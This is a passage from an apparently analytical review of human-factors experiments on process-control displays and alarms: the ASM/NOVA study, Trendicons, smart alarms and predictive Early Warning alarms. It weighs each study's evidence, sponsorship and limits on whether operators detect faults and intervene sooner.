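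The alarms may have differed as well. An operator whose alarm sounds three minutes into a fault has less time to detect the fault unaided than one whose alarm sounds after six, and in at least one scenario an alarm helped the traditional group find the problem sooner. Some of the 38-point gap could therefore be due to alarm timing. Reising argues that the study was conservative, because the traditional screens were better than the industry norm and the new plant's simulator matched its real console less closely. Both points are reasonable, but they don't account for the differences in training or alarms.

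Even if the displays produced the whole gain, it would not be clear which of their features were responsible. *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), an account by Errington in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, lists nine features of the new design, including graphs of past values, several levels of detail on view at once, linked windows that open together, alarms built into the navigation tabs, sparing use of colour, and quick access to procedures. To isolate the effect of the graphs, the researchers would have had to add them to the old screens and change nothing else. The improvement in scenario 8 suggests that some of the overall gain came from features that helped operators find information once they knew something was wrong.

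### Who paid for the test

NOVA and the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, whose research had produced the new design, paid for the study. Honeywell, which sells control systems to chemical plants and refineries, leads the consortium. Errington worked for Human Centered Solutions, a consultancy in the consortium, and DeMaere had become a partner there by the time the paper came out. *Improved Operation Through Advanced Operator Interfaces* (Reising, 2004) presented the results at a Honeywell user conference, then described an "operator cockpit" for Honeywell's customers.

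The team also combined the test results with six years of incident records from the older plant and estimated that better displays would be worth about $870,000 a year there on average, with a median of $800,000. Experts from the plant supplied some of the ranges assumed in the estimate. The figure is a projection from simulator sessions, and nobody had measured such a saving in a working plant.

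Since then the figures have become a standard selling point. Reising and Bullemer (2015) observed in *Operator Situation Awareness and Delivering ASM-compliant High Performance HMIs* that many vendors were promoting "high performance" and "ASM-compliant" displays. Lee and Olsen (2025) reprinted the 2004 results in a refining magazine as improvements "after implementing" advanced displays. Lee heads User Centered Design Services, and Olsen works for Emerson, another maker of control systems. The 2004 study compared two groups of operators who each kept their existing displays, but Lee and Olsen's wording suggests that a plant changed its displays and its operators then improved.

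### The same operators on both displays

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) avoided the problem of comparing two plants by testing the same operators on both displays. Its *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009) describes how eight operators from a coal-fired station in Nebraska ran four scenarios on their existing screens and on a new set. Half the operators started with the old screens and half with the new. The new screens had built-in trend graphs, a permanent overview, and pointers that showed each value against its normal range. All eight had years of practice on the old screens but only a 90-minute introduction to the new ones.

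The scenarios took about as long on either display. Duration was a poor measure, because fixed waiting times filled much of one scenario and any serious delay in another would have shut the unit down. The most striking difference came when a damper that controlled the boiler's air supply stuck while operators were reducing the station's output. The first time operators met this fault, all four with the new displays noticed it and none of the four with the old ones did. After the groups swapped displays, three of the four now using the old ones noticed it, probably because they already knew what to look for, and two of the four now using the new ones did.

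Results for other faults were less encouraging. Operators found a second stuck damper faster on the old screens, because the new ones did not make it obvious when a damper failed to follow a command. In the hardest scenario, halving the output quickly after a pump failed, one operator on each display lost the unit completely. Operators' comments favoured the new displays much more clearly than the measurements did. Several were glad to have the graphs ready, since they would have had no time to set them up in an emergency. PAS, which prepared the report, had published a handbook on the new style of display, so the report's mixed measurements are more persuasive than its enthusiastic summary. The test gives some evidence that operators may notice a particular fault more often with the new displays, but not that they generally intervene sooner.

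### Overviews watched on video

The consortium later paid for a test that came closer to isolating the effect of the overview display. In *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays*, Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues (2010) showed 18 refinery operators recordings of upsets on two overviews with the same variables. One was a conventional plant diagram with numbers. The other used shapes to show how close each value was to its normal and alarm limits and how quickly it was moving towards them. The operators called out changes while doing a matching task on another screen, because people in control rooms usually have other work to do while they monitor.

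Operators detected 28.8% of the changes with the shapes and 11.9% with the diagram. They also answered more questions about the state of the plant correctly with the shapes (62.8% against 56.4%). The advantage was smaller in complex scenarios, and the researchers suspected that the number of shapes overwhelmed operators. Even with the shapes, experienced operators missed about seven changes in ten, so an overview display does not guarantee that supervisors will notice what it shows.

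The operators in this experiment saw more, but they could not act sooner because they were watching a video. The results also don't show how quickly they noticed each change. The researchers acknowledge that they changed both the layout and the shapes, so they could not be sure which had helped, though the operators thought it was the shapes.

### New alarm lists and fewer alarms

Other researchers have changed the alarms rather than the process graphics. Most modern control rooms show alarms in a list sorted by time. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* explains that these scrolling lists replaced the fixed tiles of older panels and become hard to use in an alarm flood. At Milford Haven, a new entry every 2.3 seconds would have kept such a list moving constantly.

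Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, tested an alternative to the ordinary alarm list with 24 certified operators, in another study funded by the consortium. Their "alarm tracker" showed alarms along a timeline, as icons with short descriptions. Operators who used it with a set strategy, dealing with alarms by area of equipment, responded to more events and made fewer false responses than with the ordinary list. The drop in false responses is important because a display that only made people react more often would have increased them. The benefit came from the display and the strategy together, and the researchers recommend training operators in both. The reported gains are in how many events operators handled and how accurately, and they don't establish that anyone acted sooner.

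Alarm design made even less difference to nuclear operators. *An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display* describes a test in which six two-person crews each completed 16 trials, using eight combinations of alarm features. Some versions reduced the number of alarms or suppressed less important ones, and the alarms appeared on tiles, in a mixture of tiles and lists, or within the process displays. The NRC found that every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, with few significant differences between designs. Because these professional crews managed well with every version, a better design had little room to improve their performance.

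In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed published attempts to reduce the number of alarms. They concluded that these attempts had been less successful than supporters expected, apparently because having fewer alarms deprived operators of useful information.

In Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, Besuijen and colleagues describe a later test at a Canadian ethylene producer that compared fewer alarms with more automation. Eleven operators handled the sudden loss of a refrigeration compressor on a simulator. As they isolated the plant, one valve stayed open although the screen showed it as closed, much as at Milford Haven, and they had to find it. In some runs they received about 250 alarms. In others, "smart" alarms that adapted to the state of the plant cut this to about five. The researchers also switched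 on or off an automatic sequence called "safe park", which reduced the operator's own control moves from about 120 to eight. Each operator tried all four combinations in random order.

Smart alarms made the work feel much easier, but the amount of gas flared stayed about the same. That amount roughly indicates how long operators took to identify the faulty valve, because the researchers measured flaring from the first alarm until the valve was identified and kept the furnace feed at the same level in every run. If operators had found the valve much sooner with five alarms than with 250, they would probably have flared less. Safe park reduced both workload and flaring. Operators had fewer moves to make, which may have given them time to look for the valve, although the automation could also have reduced flaring per minute.

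*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), a journal article on a very similar test with 11 operators, is more favourable to smart alarms. It covers six scenarios, adds an intermediate alarm design, and reports that both the alarms and the automation significantly affected workload and performance. But the statistical test it describes covers workload and flaring together, so a strong effect on workload could have produced much of that result. Smart alarms clearly made these upsets less taxing, but there is weaker evidence that they led operators to act earlier.

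### Alarm priorities and procedures in Turin

Researchers in Turin have since studied whether it helps to mark which alarms matter most. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people, mostly engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. One group had uncoloured alarms and paper procedures. A second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. A third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these plus an AI system that recommended actions.

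The 2024 article reports how helpful the participants found these aids. In the first scenario, people with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated the help they got in telling priorities apart at 4.38 out of 5, while those without colours rated it at 2.81. The lower rating is to be expected, since that group didn't have the feature. Ratings for the procedures differed little between paper and screen, and the AI system did not raise them. These ratings measure how much support people felt they had, not when they acted.

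A companion paper, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), reports that the group without alarm priorities took longer to react and to respond. The main article defines reaction time as the time taken to switch a valve to manual control, and response time as the time taken to then set it correctly, so both measure intervention directly. Some people in this group also followed the wrong procedure first because they couldn't tell which alarm was critical. Priorities therefore seem to have helped people act sooner, but the paper doesn't report the difference in seconds or minutes, and experienced operators might already know which alarms to put first.

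In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but all of them also attended to less important alarms. Many of those with the AI system preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI's advice only when they were running out of time. When the advice and the procedures seemed to conflict, they stopped using the AI.

The Turin team also saw that a display or procedure can prompt the wrong intervention. One participant who meant to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same shade of blue. Some procedures called for an adjustment without specifying how long to wait for it to work, and participants short of time were tempted to act again immediately.

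## Trend icons, trend graphs and digital values compared

The NOVA test could not separate the effect of trend graphs from that of the other new features. Harvey Smallman and Maia Cook, of the San Diego research company Pacific Science & Engineering, ran a narrower experiment, published in 2014. They compared how soon people noticed trouble when the same readings appeared as plain numbers, as trend graphs or as small icons that mark a worsening trend. People using the icons noticed trouble soonest. People using trend graphs or numbers noticed most problems only after they had become critical.

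### Waiting for alarms or looking for trouble

The researchers developed the icons from site visits and interviews. After visiting the refinery and chemical plant in 2011, they spent four months of 2012 interviewing 27 experts who worked with unmanned vehicles, mostly drones. Cook and Smallman (2013) report in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that thirteen of the experts worked for a commercial drone company, eight trained crews for the US Air Force, five came from a military test site and one specialised in unmanned boats. Twenty-two of the 27 had controlled a vehicle themselves.

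On a chart of the tasks in a drone mission, the company's experts marked who did each task at the time and who should do it in about 20 years, when one person might supervise several vehicles. They marked nearly all the current tasks as done by people alone. For the future, they wanted automation to take over much of the detecting and assessing of problems, but people to stay more involved in deciding what to do.

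Drone crews monitored engine temperatures and oil pressures on screens that showed only current values. They circled important readings on the screen with a dry-erase marker and wrote the starting values beside them, so that they could see later how far each had moved. One pilot trainer felt, without having measured it, that developing and teaching such work-arounds took up about 90% of the training. Nuclear operators had developed a similar work-around with their printed screens.

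Smallman and Cook derived two monitoring loops from the plant visits and interviews. In the reactive loop, the operator has no particular plan for what to watch and waits for an alarm. When one sounds, the operator works out whether it matters, looks for the cause, chooses a remedy and goes back to waiting. Diagnosis therefore starts when time is already short, and further alarms may interrupt it.

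Pilots of the Reaper, a large military drone, for example, get an alert when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. The aircraft will return by itself if it is in a mode that puts speed ahead of altitude, but not if the speed lever is less than fully forward to save fuel. The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to check several other displays to find out whether to intervene.

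In the proactive loop, the operator starts before anything is wrong. They choose a hypothesis to test, such as "the process is stable", and a few readings that would reveal trouble, then check the readings against the hypothesis. If a reading departs from normal, the operator estimates whether the deviation will become a problem, looks for the cause while there is still time, corrects it and resumes monitoring.

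The researchers based the reactive loop on operators' accounts of their work. They assembled the proactive loop, an ideal, from experts' advice, earlier research and military doctrine. Real work usually looks worse than an ideal, and their comparison lists several drawbacks of reactive monitoring but only one of proactive monitoring.

The comparison acknowledges the delay that can result from watching the wrong few readings, but it omits the cost of premature intervention. An operator who keeps testing whether the process is stable will sometimes wrongly decide that it is not, and intervene too early.

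### What the icon shows

The researchers' icon, called a Trendicon, has a bar, a triangle and an outline. The bar grows up or down from a centre line marking the normal value, and short "jet trails" behind the triangle show how fast the reading is changing. The outline is bold while the reading moves away from normal. The fill stays grey until the reading reaches an alarm limit, then turns yellow or red.

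For the tank with a normal level of 50% and an alarm at 80%, the icon would look like this:

| State of the tank | Bar | Triangle | Outline | Fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and rising | Short, above the line | Up | Bold | Grey |
| 60% and falling after a repair | Short, above the line | Down | Thin | Grey |
| 40% and falling | Short, below the line | Down | Bold | Grey |
| 82% and rising | Long, above the line | Up | Bold | Alarm colour |
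| 82% and falling after a repair | Long, above the line | Down | Thin | Alarm colour |

A numeric display shows "60" in both of the first two rows, although one tank is heading for an overflow and the other is recovering. An alarm colour also does not distinguish between the tanks in the last two rows, so an operator who responds to colour alone may spend time on a tank that is already draining while another fills.

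The icon shows how fast a value is changing and whether the change is for the worse. It does not show the exact level or the time left before a limit, so an operator who needs those has to open the graph behind the icon. The icon also works only if someone has defined "normal" correctly. On the Deepwater Horizon, where the normal drill pipe pressure kept changing, an icon with a fixed normal value could have marked a dangerous rise as a recovery if the pressure had started below that value.

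### Four, 12 or 24 readings at once

In the 2014 experiment, participants watched for readings that were starting to depart from normal. The researchers showed them 4, 12 or 24 readings at a time, as digital values, trend graphs or Trendicons. Every participant used all three formats, which avoids the main weakness of the NOVA study.

A detection counted as proactive if it came before the problem became critical. Most detections with Trendicons were proactive, and people achieved this after very little training. With digital values and trend graphs, most were reactive. Showing people the history of each reading was not enough to make them notice problems early, even though, unlike the operators on NOVA's older console, they did not have to call up or search for anything.

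The researchers also estimated each format's effective span of control, meaning how many readings a person could oversee while still detecting problems proactively. Based on performance with three sizes of display, it was nearly five times as large with Trendicons as with the other formats. This estimate applies to noticing problems, so it does not show that one operator could run five plants. Suppose that ten readings produce one fault an hour and that each fault takes 4 minutes to diagnose, as in the tank example. Because the icons would not shorten diagnosis, an operator with 50 readings would face five faults an hour and spend 20 minutes diagnosing them instead of 4, and some of the faults would overlap.

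The experiment measured when people noticed a deviation, so it also did not establish that they would intervene sooner. An operator who has noticed a deviation may still wait, as the crew on the Deepwater Horizon did for 11 minutes. But operators have to notice a deviation before they can respond to it, and the results are strong evidence that the format of a reading can change when they notice.

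### Why a graph can fail where an icon works

A trend graph shows whether a reading is getting worse, but the operator has to read the graph to notice. An operator monitoring 24 graphs must check each one in turn, because a worsening graph doesn't stand out from across the screen. At 2 seconds per graph, a full round takes 48 seconds, and the operator has to remember the early graphs to compare them with the later ones. Control room operators also have other work, so they may not finish a round.

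A rising line on a trend graph is a bad sign if the value is above normal and a good sign if it is below. The viewer therefore has to combine the line's slope with its position on every graph, and cannot just search for rising lines. With Trendicons, the software combines the two, so the viewer can search for bold outlines, which are quick to spot among thin ones.

This was the researchers' explanation, which the 2014 experiment did not test separately. The icons differed from the graphs in several ways at once, including the bar, the triangle and the outline. The group tested the explanation in a second experiment in 2015, which found that people were faster and more accurate when cues to worsening were added to ordinary trend graphs.

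That experiment also repeated the comparison between the original icons and plain graphs. Twenty-four students acted as supervisors monitoring the energy use of 24 robot vacuum cleaners. They saw still pictures of all 24 readings, with three, six or nine heading for a critical limit. In one task they had to pick the reading that was worst at that moment, in another the one that would become critical next, and in a third they had to rank the next three to become critical.

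The students were more accurate with Trendicons than with plain graphs in all three tasks. They were clearly faster only in the ranking task, and their advantage in picking the next critical reading fell just short of statistical significance. Some of these differences were small, and the format accounted for as little as 2% of the variation in response times. The gain may have been more modest partly because the students knew that every picture contained a problem and had been told to find it. An icon that attracts attention should help more when people have to notice an unexpected change.

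The size of the graphs may also have mattered. Each took up about 1.9 degrees of the viewer's field of vision, or about 2 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. Each graph plotted 60 readings, so the latest ten occupied about 3 millimetres. The icons summarised the change over those ten readings in a single shape. Larger graphs would have been easier to read, but 24 of them would have filled more of the screen and taken longer to scan.

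An icon's trend is estimated from ten readings, so it is subject to noise like any other measured rate. For the tank, with a reading every 10 seconds and noise of 0.5 points, the standard error of a slope through ten readings is 0.33 points a minute. The leak-free rise of 2 points a minute is six times that, so the outline would reliably turn bold within about a minute and a half.

Now suppose the operator has 24 such tanks, all steady and slightly above their normal level. If the outline turned bold at an apparent rise of 0.5 points a minute, chance alone would make one or two of the 24 outlines bold at any moment. A threshold of 1 point a minute would almost eliminate these false signals, but a real rise of 0.5 points a minute would usually leave the outline thin. Designers of trend icons therefore face the same choice between late and false signals as alarm designers. A bold outline is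 less disruptive than an alarm, but operators who often see it for no reason may stop looking for it.

### Why people underrated the icons

Participants in the 2014 experiment at first underestimated how much the Trendicons would help them. The researchers asked about this because many control systems let operators arrange their own screens. If operators choose the format they expect to work best and are wrong, a flexible system will leave them with worse displays than a fixed one.

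In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) explain such misjudgements by a theory of the same name, which they define as misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They trace this faith to the mistaken beliefs that seeing is easy, that it is accurate and that it takes in the whole scene. People take in only a small part of what is in front of them, and the brain fills in the rest. In one well-known experiment, a stranger stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two men then carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. Most of the pedestrians continued without noticing.

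The theory came from studies for the US Navy, which was interested in replacing its flat tactical maps with three-dimensional views. Users liked miniature 3D ships and aircraft and expected them to help, but they identified vehicles better with plain military symbols. One reason is that many aircraft look alike when drawn realistically, whereas designers can make symbols as different as they like.

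A display can also be realistic in time. A gauge shows only the present value, as a person standing in the plant would see only the present state of the equipment, so anyone who wants to know what has changed must remember earlier values. In tests by Smallman and St. John, people's detection of changes on a busy naval display could be close to chance even while they were actively monitoring it. A tool that automatically listed important changes in a table cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated missed changes.

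The researchers then tried an instant replay, which let people watch earlier events again at high speed. Many participants and some of the researchers' colleagues expected it to be useful, but it was worse than no tool at all, because people watching the replay missed new changes on the live display. Participants had overrated the realistic replay and underrated the table, much as others later underrated the Trendicons. *Naïve Realism* (2011), a later article on the theory, reports that making displays more realistic often impaired performance in other tests too.

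Naive realism fits digital values well, since a live number shows only the present, but it explains less about trend graphs. A graph of past values is not realistic in this sense, and Smallman and St. John themselves present it as the alternative to a realistic gauge. Participants who expected graphs to beat Trendicons may simply have been used to graphs and never have seen a Trendicon. Familiarity would also explain why participants underrated the icons only at first. Under either explanation, a designer who asks operators which display they prefer may get a misleading answer.

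### Sponsors, patents and independent evidence

Two organisations with an interest in the result paid for the research. The Office of Naval Research supported part of the 2014 experiment through a contract with Pacific Science & Engineering for work on supervising unmanned systems. Its contract notice, *Visual Analytics and Automation Schema for Future Unmanned Systems* (2012), records an award of $1,735,112. Fisher-Rosemount Systems, an Emerson company, also contributed. Emerson sells control systems to process plants and could sell the icons as part of them.

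Fisher-Rosemount owns the resulting patents, which include Cook, Manes and colleagues' *Systems and methods to graphically display process control system information* (2018) and Cook, Manes and colleagues' *Graphical process variable trend monitoring in a process control system* (2019), which covers "graphic trend symbols". The inventors include Smallman, Cook and Mark Nixon, who oversaw the research for the company. The European version, Nixon, Cook and colleagues' *Graphical Process Variable Trend Monitoring for a Process Control System* (2016), traces the invention to a filing of 15 March 2013, so the team applied for a patent before publishing the experiment. These ties make an independent replication more valuable, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

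No independent group seems to have published one. The 2015 experiment came from the same company, as did related work by Rieth, Cook and Ngo (2015), who used computational models in *Displays for Effective Human-Agent Teaming* to evaluate how displays direct attention.

In contrast, an independent study of other process displays found that the form of the display made no meaningful difference to people's understanding or performance. Bowden (2014), in *Influences of Display Design and Task Management Strategy on Situation Awareness*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, compared displays that presented and arranged information in different ways. Bowden measured how well people understood the state of the process and how soon they predicted deviations and responded. The way people chose to manage competing tasks had a much larger effect on performance and workload than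 the display did.

Bowden's result does not directly contradict the icon experiment, because rearranging readings or changing their form does not necessarily make a worsening trend stand out. But it is evidence against the general claim that newer styles of display make operators faster. If Smallman and Cook's explanation is right, the gain depends on whether the display highlights worsening readings, and a redesign that doesn't may achieve little.

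### A trend board for several missions

In 2013 it took two or more people to operate one drone, and the US Department of Defense wanted one person to supervise several. Earlier attempts to give one operator more aircraft, including a programme for the Predator drone, had limited success. Smallman and Cook proposed a display called the Contextualized Trend Board for this future supervisor.

Each mission has a row on the board, which shows its name, type, schedule, risk and importance, with icons for its main performance measures. Other columns show outside conditions, such as the weather, and the supervisor's options. In the researchers' example, a large red bar marks the risk to a communications mission. Another icon shows that the mission's resilience is declining, and the icon's right edge is red because the software predicts that the decline will become critical. The supervisor can see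 a likely cause in the weather column and start the diagnosis before opening another screen.

Unlike the icons for process plants, the board includes a forecast, which makes it partly a predictive display. It also replaces readings from single instruments with scores for whole missions. An operator who doubts an oil temperature can compare it with a reading from a second sensor. Software calculates a "resilience" score from many readings and assumptions, so a supervisor would find it much harder to tell whether a fall in the score was real. The forecast depends on the same assumptions. A forecast for the tank takes one subtraction and one division, but a forecast for a mission requires a model of the vehicles, their task and the weather.

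The Air Force trainers whom Cook and Smallman interviewed wanted immediate access to the type and severity of any anomaly the automation detected, and were willing to look up details such as how long it would probably last. But a supervisor deciding when to step in may need information about timing before type and severity. A severe problem that will take an hour to become critical can wait while the supervisor deals with a milder one that will become critical in five minutes.

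Smallman and Cook presented the board as an initial prototype that they were still refining with military experts. They reported no test of it, and nobody seems to have published one since. The 2014 experiment supports using icons to draw attention to worsening readings, but it did not test mission scores, forecasts or the choice between courses of action.

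## Rate-of-change cues and advance warning of alarms: experiments with simulated plants

A Trendicon shows an operator that a reading is getting worse, but not how many minutes are left. Other displays are meant to show this, either by adding the rate of change to the trend graph or by announcing alarms before they sound. Most of the people who tried them were students working with simulated plants. In the most fully reported experiment, students who had advance notice of alarms diagnosed faults about 20 seconds sooner, but no more accurately.

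### The rate as a number or as a line

Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011) added the rate of change to an ordinary trend graph, either as a number or as a straight line, and tested both versions on undergraduates in a simulation (*Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*). Performance improved, and the line helped more than the number.

A numerical rate is exact, but it does not show which of two readings is more urgent. The tank at 60%, rising by 2 points a minute, is ten minutes from its alarm. A second tank with the same limit, at 75% and rising by 1 point a minute, is five minutes away. An operator who compared only the rates would attend to the wrong tank first. The line may have helped more because it has the same scale as the graph behind it, so the operator can follow it by eye to the alarm limit and see roughly when the value will get there. Changing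 the scale makes the line steeper or flatter but does not change when it meets the limit. Both cues depend on a measured rate, so noise in the readings will make the number flicker and the line swing.

Yin and colleagues described their result as a first step towards putting such cues on industrial screens. Control room operators do much of their monitoring on the schematic, the diagram of pipes and vessels, and have to open a graph to see any cue on it. In *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015) therefore applied the idea to the schematic, using displays that show predictions.

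People may not need a forecast to respond faster. In an experiment with a simulated power plant, people had to detect and handle two kinds of fault, one affecting part of the plant and the other all of it. The displays were based on project management charts, which compare progress with a schedule. Information about past trends significantly shortened response times, with or without predictions. Results for history alone were worse in the Trendicon experiment, where people with trend graphs noticed most problems only after the problems had become critical. But the tasks differed, because people watching 24 small graphs for the first sign of trouble have to search, while people handling a fault already know which graph they need.

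### Pilots and a marker five seconds ahead

A forecast can even make people's judgement slightly worse. *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information on Ability of Transport Pilot* (Trujillo, 1994) tested 18 airline pilots for NASA on how well they could judge the time left before an alert. One reason for the research was Eastern Air Lines flight 855, on which missing seals let oil leak from all three engines. After the crew shut one engine down, the oil in the other two kept falling for 15 to 20 minutes before the low-oil alerts came on, and by then it was too late to save those engines.

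Each pilot watched a round dial for 5 or 10 seconds while its value rose or fell. The dial then disappeared, and the pilot estimated, in steps of 10 seconds, how long the value would take to reach the alert range. The true answer was between 20 and 80 seconds. The standard dial had only a pointer and a digital reading. A "history" dial added a mark where the value had been 5 seconds earlier, and a "predictive" dial added a mark where it would be 5 seconds later. The prediction was always exactly right, although the pilots did not know that.

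| Dial | Average error in the estimate | Pilots' overall rating (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 seconds | 0 |
| History | 21 seconds | 0.6 |
| Predictive | 20 seconds | 2.2 |

The 18 professional pilots clearly preferred the predictive dial and felt surer of their answers with it, but its perfect forecasts did not make them more accurate. They were most accurate with the standard dial, though the differences were small and the type of dial accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

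The forecast covered only the next 5 seconds, so the pilots had to extend it. Most said they estimated the gap between the pointer and the mark, worked out how many such gaps would fit into the distance to the alert range, and multiplied by five. This method magnifies small mistakes. The value always stopped 50 units short of the alert range. If it was moving at 3 units every 5 seconds, the alert was 83 seconds away, but a pilot who misread the gap by one unit, about one degree of arc on the dial, and took it as 4 would have answered 63. With the standard dial, most pilots could not explain how they reached their answers. Trujillo suggests that they judged the movement directly, without calculating, and that this worked better. They may also simply have been used to that dial.

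The way the value moved affected pilots' estimates of the time left far more than the dial did. When the value moved at a steady rate, pilots overestimated the time left by 8 seconds on average. They underestimated it by 5 seconds when the value was slowing down, and by 22 seconds when it sped up and then slowed. They allowed some extra time for the slowing, but not enough. A supervisor may intervene late after overestimating the time left, or prematurely after underestimating it.

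Two of the pilots told Trujillo that they did not care how long they saw the dial, because they would act only when the value reached the alert range. Even a perfect estimate of when that would happen would not have made them intervene earlier. Two others wanted the display to show when the alert would come, because they worried about fixating on one dial while they worked it out.

### Early Warning in a simulated distillation unit

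Engineers in Singapore built Early Warning, a display for chemical plants that lists each alarm before it sounds, with the number of seconds remaining. It grew out of a predictive algorithm that Xu, Yin and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Proactive alarms monitoring using predictive technologies* as a way for operators to anticipate alarm floods.

Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, tested advance warning of alarms with 61 chemical engineering students, nearly all in their third or fourth year. The students monitored a simulated depropanizer, a distillation unit that separates propane and lighter substances from butane and heavier ones. It had 23 measured variables, eight of them with alarms. One screen showed a schematic of the unit with live values, and students could click any variable to see a graph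 of its last 20 seconds. A second screen showed the alarms in a list and as triangles on a timeline. With Early Warning switched on, the timeline extended into the future and the list included alarms that had not yet sounded.

Each student did one set of three tasks with the warnings and one set without, with the sets in random order. The researchers discarded the first task in each set as practice, without telling the students. In each task the unit developed a fault, such as a failing pump or a loss of feed, and the student had to pick the cause from a list of nine options as soon as they were ready. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer from the right part of the unit scored 0.5, and any other answer scored 0. The researchers told the students that speed and accuracy both mattered.

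For the four faults that counted, the display warned of 19 alarms an average of 28 seconds before they sounded, with a range of 8 to 45 seconds.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 144 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Median time to diagnosis | 126 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Average accuracy | 0.701 | 0.648 |
| Accuracy of the 21 highest scorers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
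| Accuracy of the 20 lowest scorers | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Chance alone would produce a difference in times this large about once in 30 experiments (p = 0.033). That figure is approximate because the test treated all the answers as independent, although each student gave several. The researchers also excluded six unusually slow answers, four of them from tasks with warnings, and this probably widened the gap between the averages slightly. The medians, which a few slow answers barely affect, differ by about 24 seconds, so the gain in speed does not depend on excluding those answers.

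The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.174), but the warnings could still have done harm. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.16 to a gain of about 0.05. The largest difference came with the failing pump, which set off eight alarms in about four minutes. Students averaged 0.597 on that fault with warnings and 0.733 without them.

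### An earlier answer from the same evidence

Mouse clicks showed how the students used the extra time. The failing pump raised the temperature at the top of the column, which set off an alarm 24 seconds into the task. Of the 30 students without warnings, 17 opened the graph of that temperature, on average 9 seconds after the alarm. For the 31 students with warnings, the notice appeared at 10 seconds. Seventeen of them opened the graph, eight of them an average of 5 seconds before the alarm. Students with warnings submitted their answers after 153 seconds on average, compared with 174 seconds for those without.

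The students had 14, 12, 31 and 15 seconds' warning of the first alarm in the four faults, so on average they learned that something was wrong about 18 seconds sooner. They answered about 20 seconds sooner. The earlier start can explain nearly all of this gain, and there is little sign that they diagnosed the faults more quickly. Operators using NOVA's new displays, by contrast, also saved time after they had located the problem.

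Adhitya and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why accuracy did not improve. Early Warning gives people the same information as the alarms, only earlier, so they go through the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion.

The reboiler, which heats the bottom of the column with hot oil, illustrates the problem. If the hot oil stops, alarms sound first for a low temperature, then for a high liquid level at the bottom of the column, and then for a low level in a drum at the top. If dirt builds up in the reboiler instead, the same three alarms sound in the same order. A student who knows in advance that all three will sound still cannot tell which fault has occurred. The flow of hot oil would distinguish the two faults, because it is zero only when the oil has stopped, but it has no alarm and so never appears among the warnings. To improve accuracy, a display would have to direct people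 to the reading that separates the possible causes.

Advance notice may also lead people to stop looking too soon. The lowest scorers opened 5.75 graphs per task without warnings and 3.80 with them. The share of their clicks that went to variables with alarms rose from 56% to 70%. The researchers see this as better focus, since the share of clicks on variables relevant to the fault also rose, from 78% to 89%. But these students' accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.29. They may have taken the list of coming alarms as enough evidence and answered before checking it.

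The whole drop in average accuracy came from this group. The published figures imply the 20 students in the middle scored about 0.7 with or without warnings. However, the researchers formed the groups after the experiment, from the same scores they then compared, and they report no significance test for the fall. A rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a change that large about one time in 20, which is weak evidence for a pattern found by searching the data. The highest scorers' steady 0.94 is also limited evidence that the warnings did no harm, because a student needed at least 3.5 points out of 4 to be in that group, and anyone whom the warnings had seriously misled would have been in another one.

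All 19 alarms the display predicted sounded, and every task contained a fault. The students therefore never had to decide whether to believe a warning, and could not respond to a fault that did not exist. They could still settle on the wrong cause too early. In a real plant, an operator who did that might close the wrong valve, which would be a premature intervention even though the warning was correct.

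More than three-quarters of the students rated the predictions as helpful. The predictions did help them answer faster, but the students, like the pilots, could not tell from their own experience whether their answers had improved.

### Students in place of operators

Adhitya and colleagues assumed that students reason the way operators do, which they acknowledge is a limitation. They chose a plant with a single unit because the students had so little experience. An operator's console can cover many times as much equipment, so the operator has to notice a warning about one unit among everything else on the screens.

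Later work involving one of the same researchers, Rajagopalan Srinivasan, casts doubt on the assumption. Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023), in *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries*, report that in their earlier studies of control room operators, experts and novices had distinct mental models of how the process works. If experts and novices differ even among operators, third-year students probably resemble the novices at best.

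Experience could change the result in either direction. An operator who has seen a reboiler lose its hot oil knows which flow to check and could use the 28 extra seconds to check it, so earlier notice might improve accuracy as well as speed. But experienced operators may also already expect the second and third alarms when they see the first, so a display that predicts them would add little. The fall among the lowest scorers is the result least likely to carry over, because plants do not normally put someone who misdiagnoses more than half of the faults in charge of a console. It may be more relevant to trainees and to experienced operators facing a fault they have never seen.

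The earlier start seems the safest finding to generalise, because noticing a message and opening a graph require little knowledge of distillation, and operators can do both at least as well as students. But many students made no visible use of the warnings. In the pump task, only eight of 31 opened the graph of the first variable before its alarm sounded. Across all the tasks, those who used a warning opened the graph an average of 14 seconds before the alarm, and used a little under half of the notice available.

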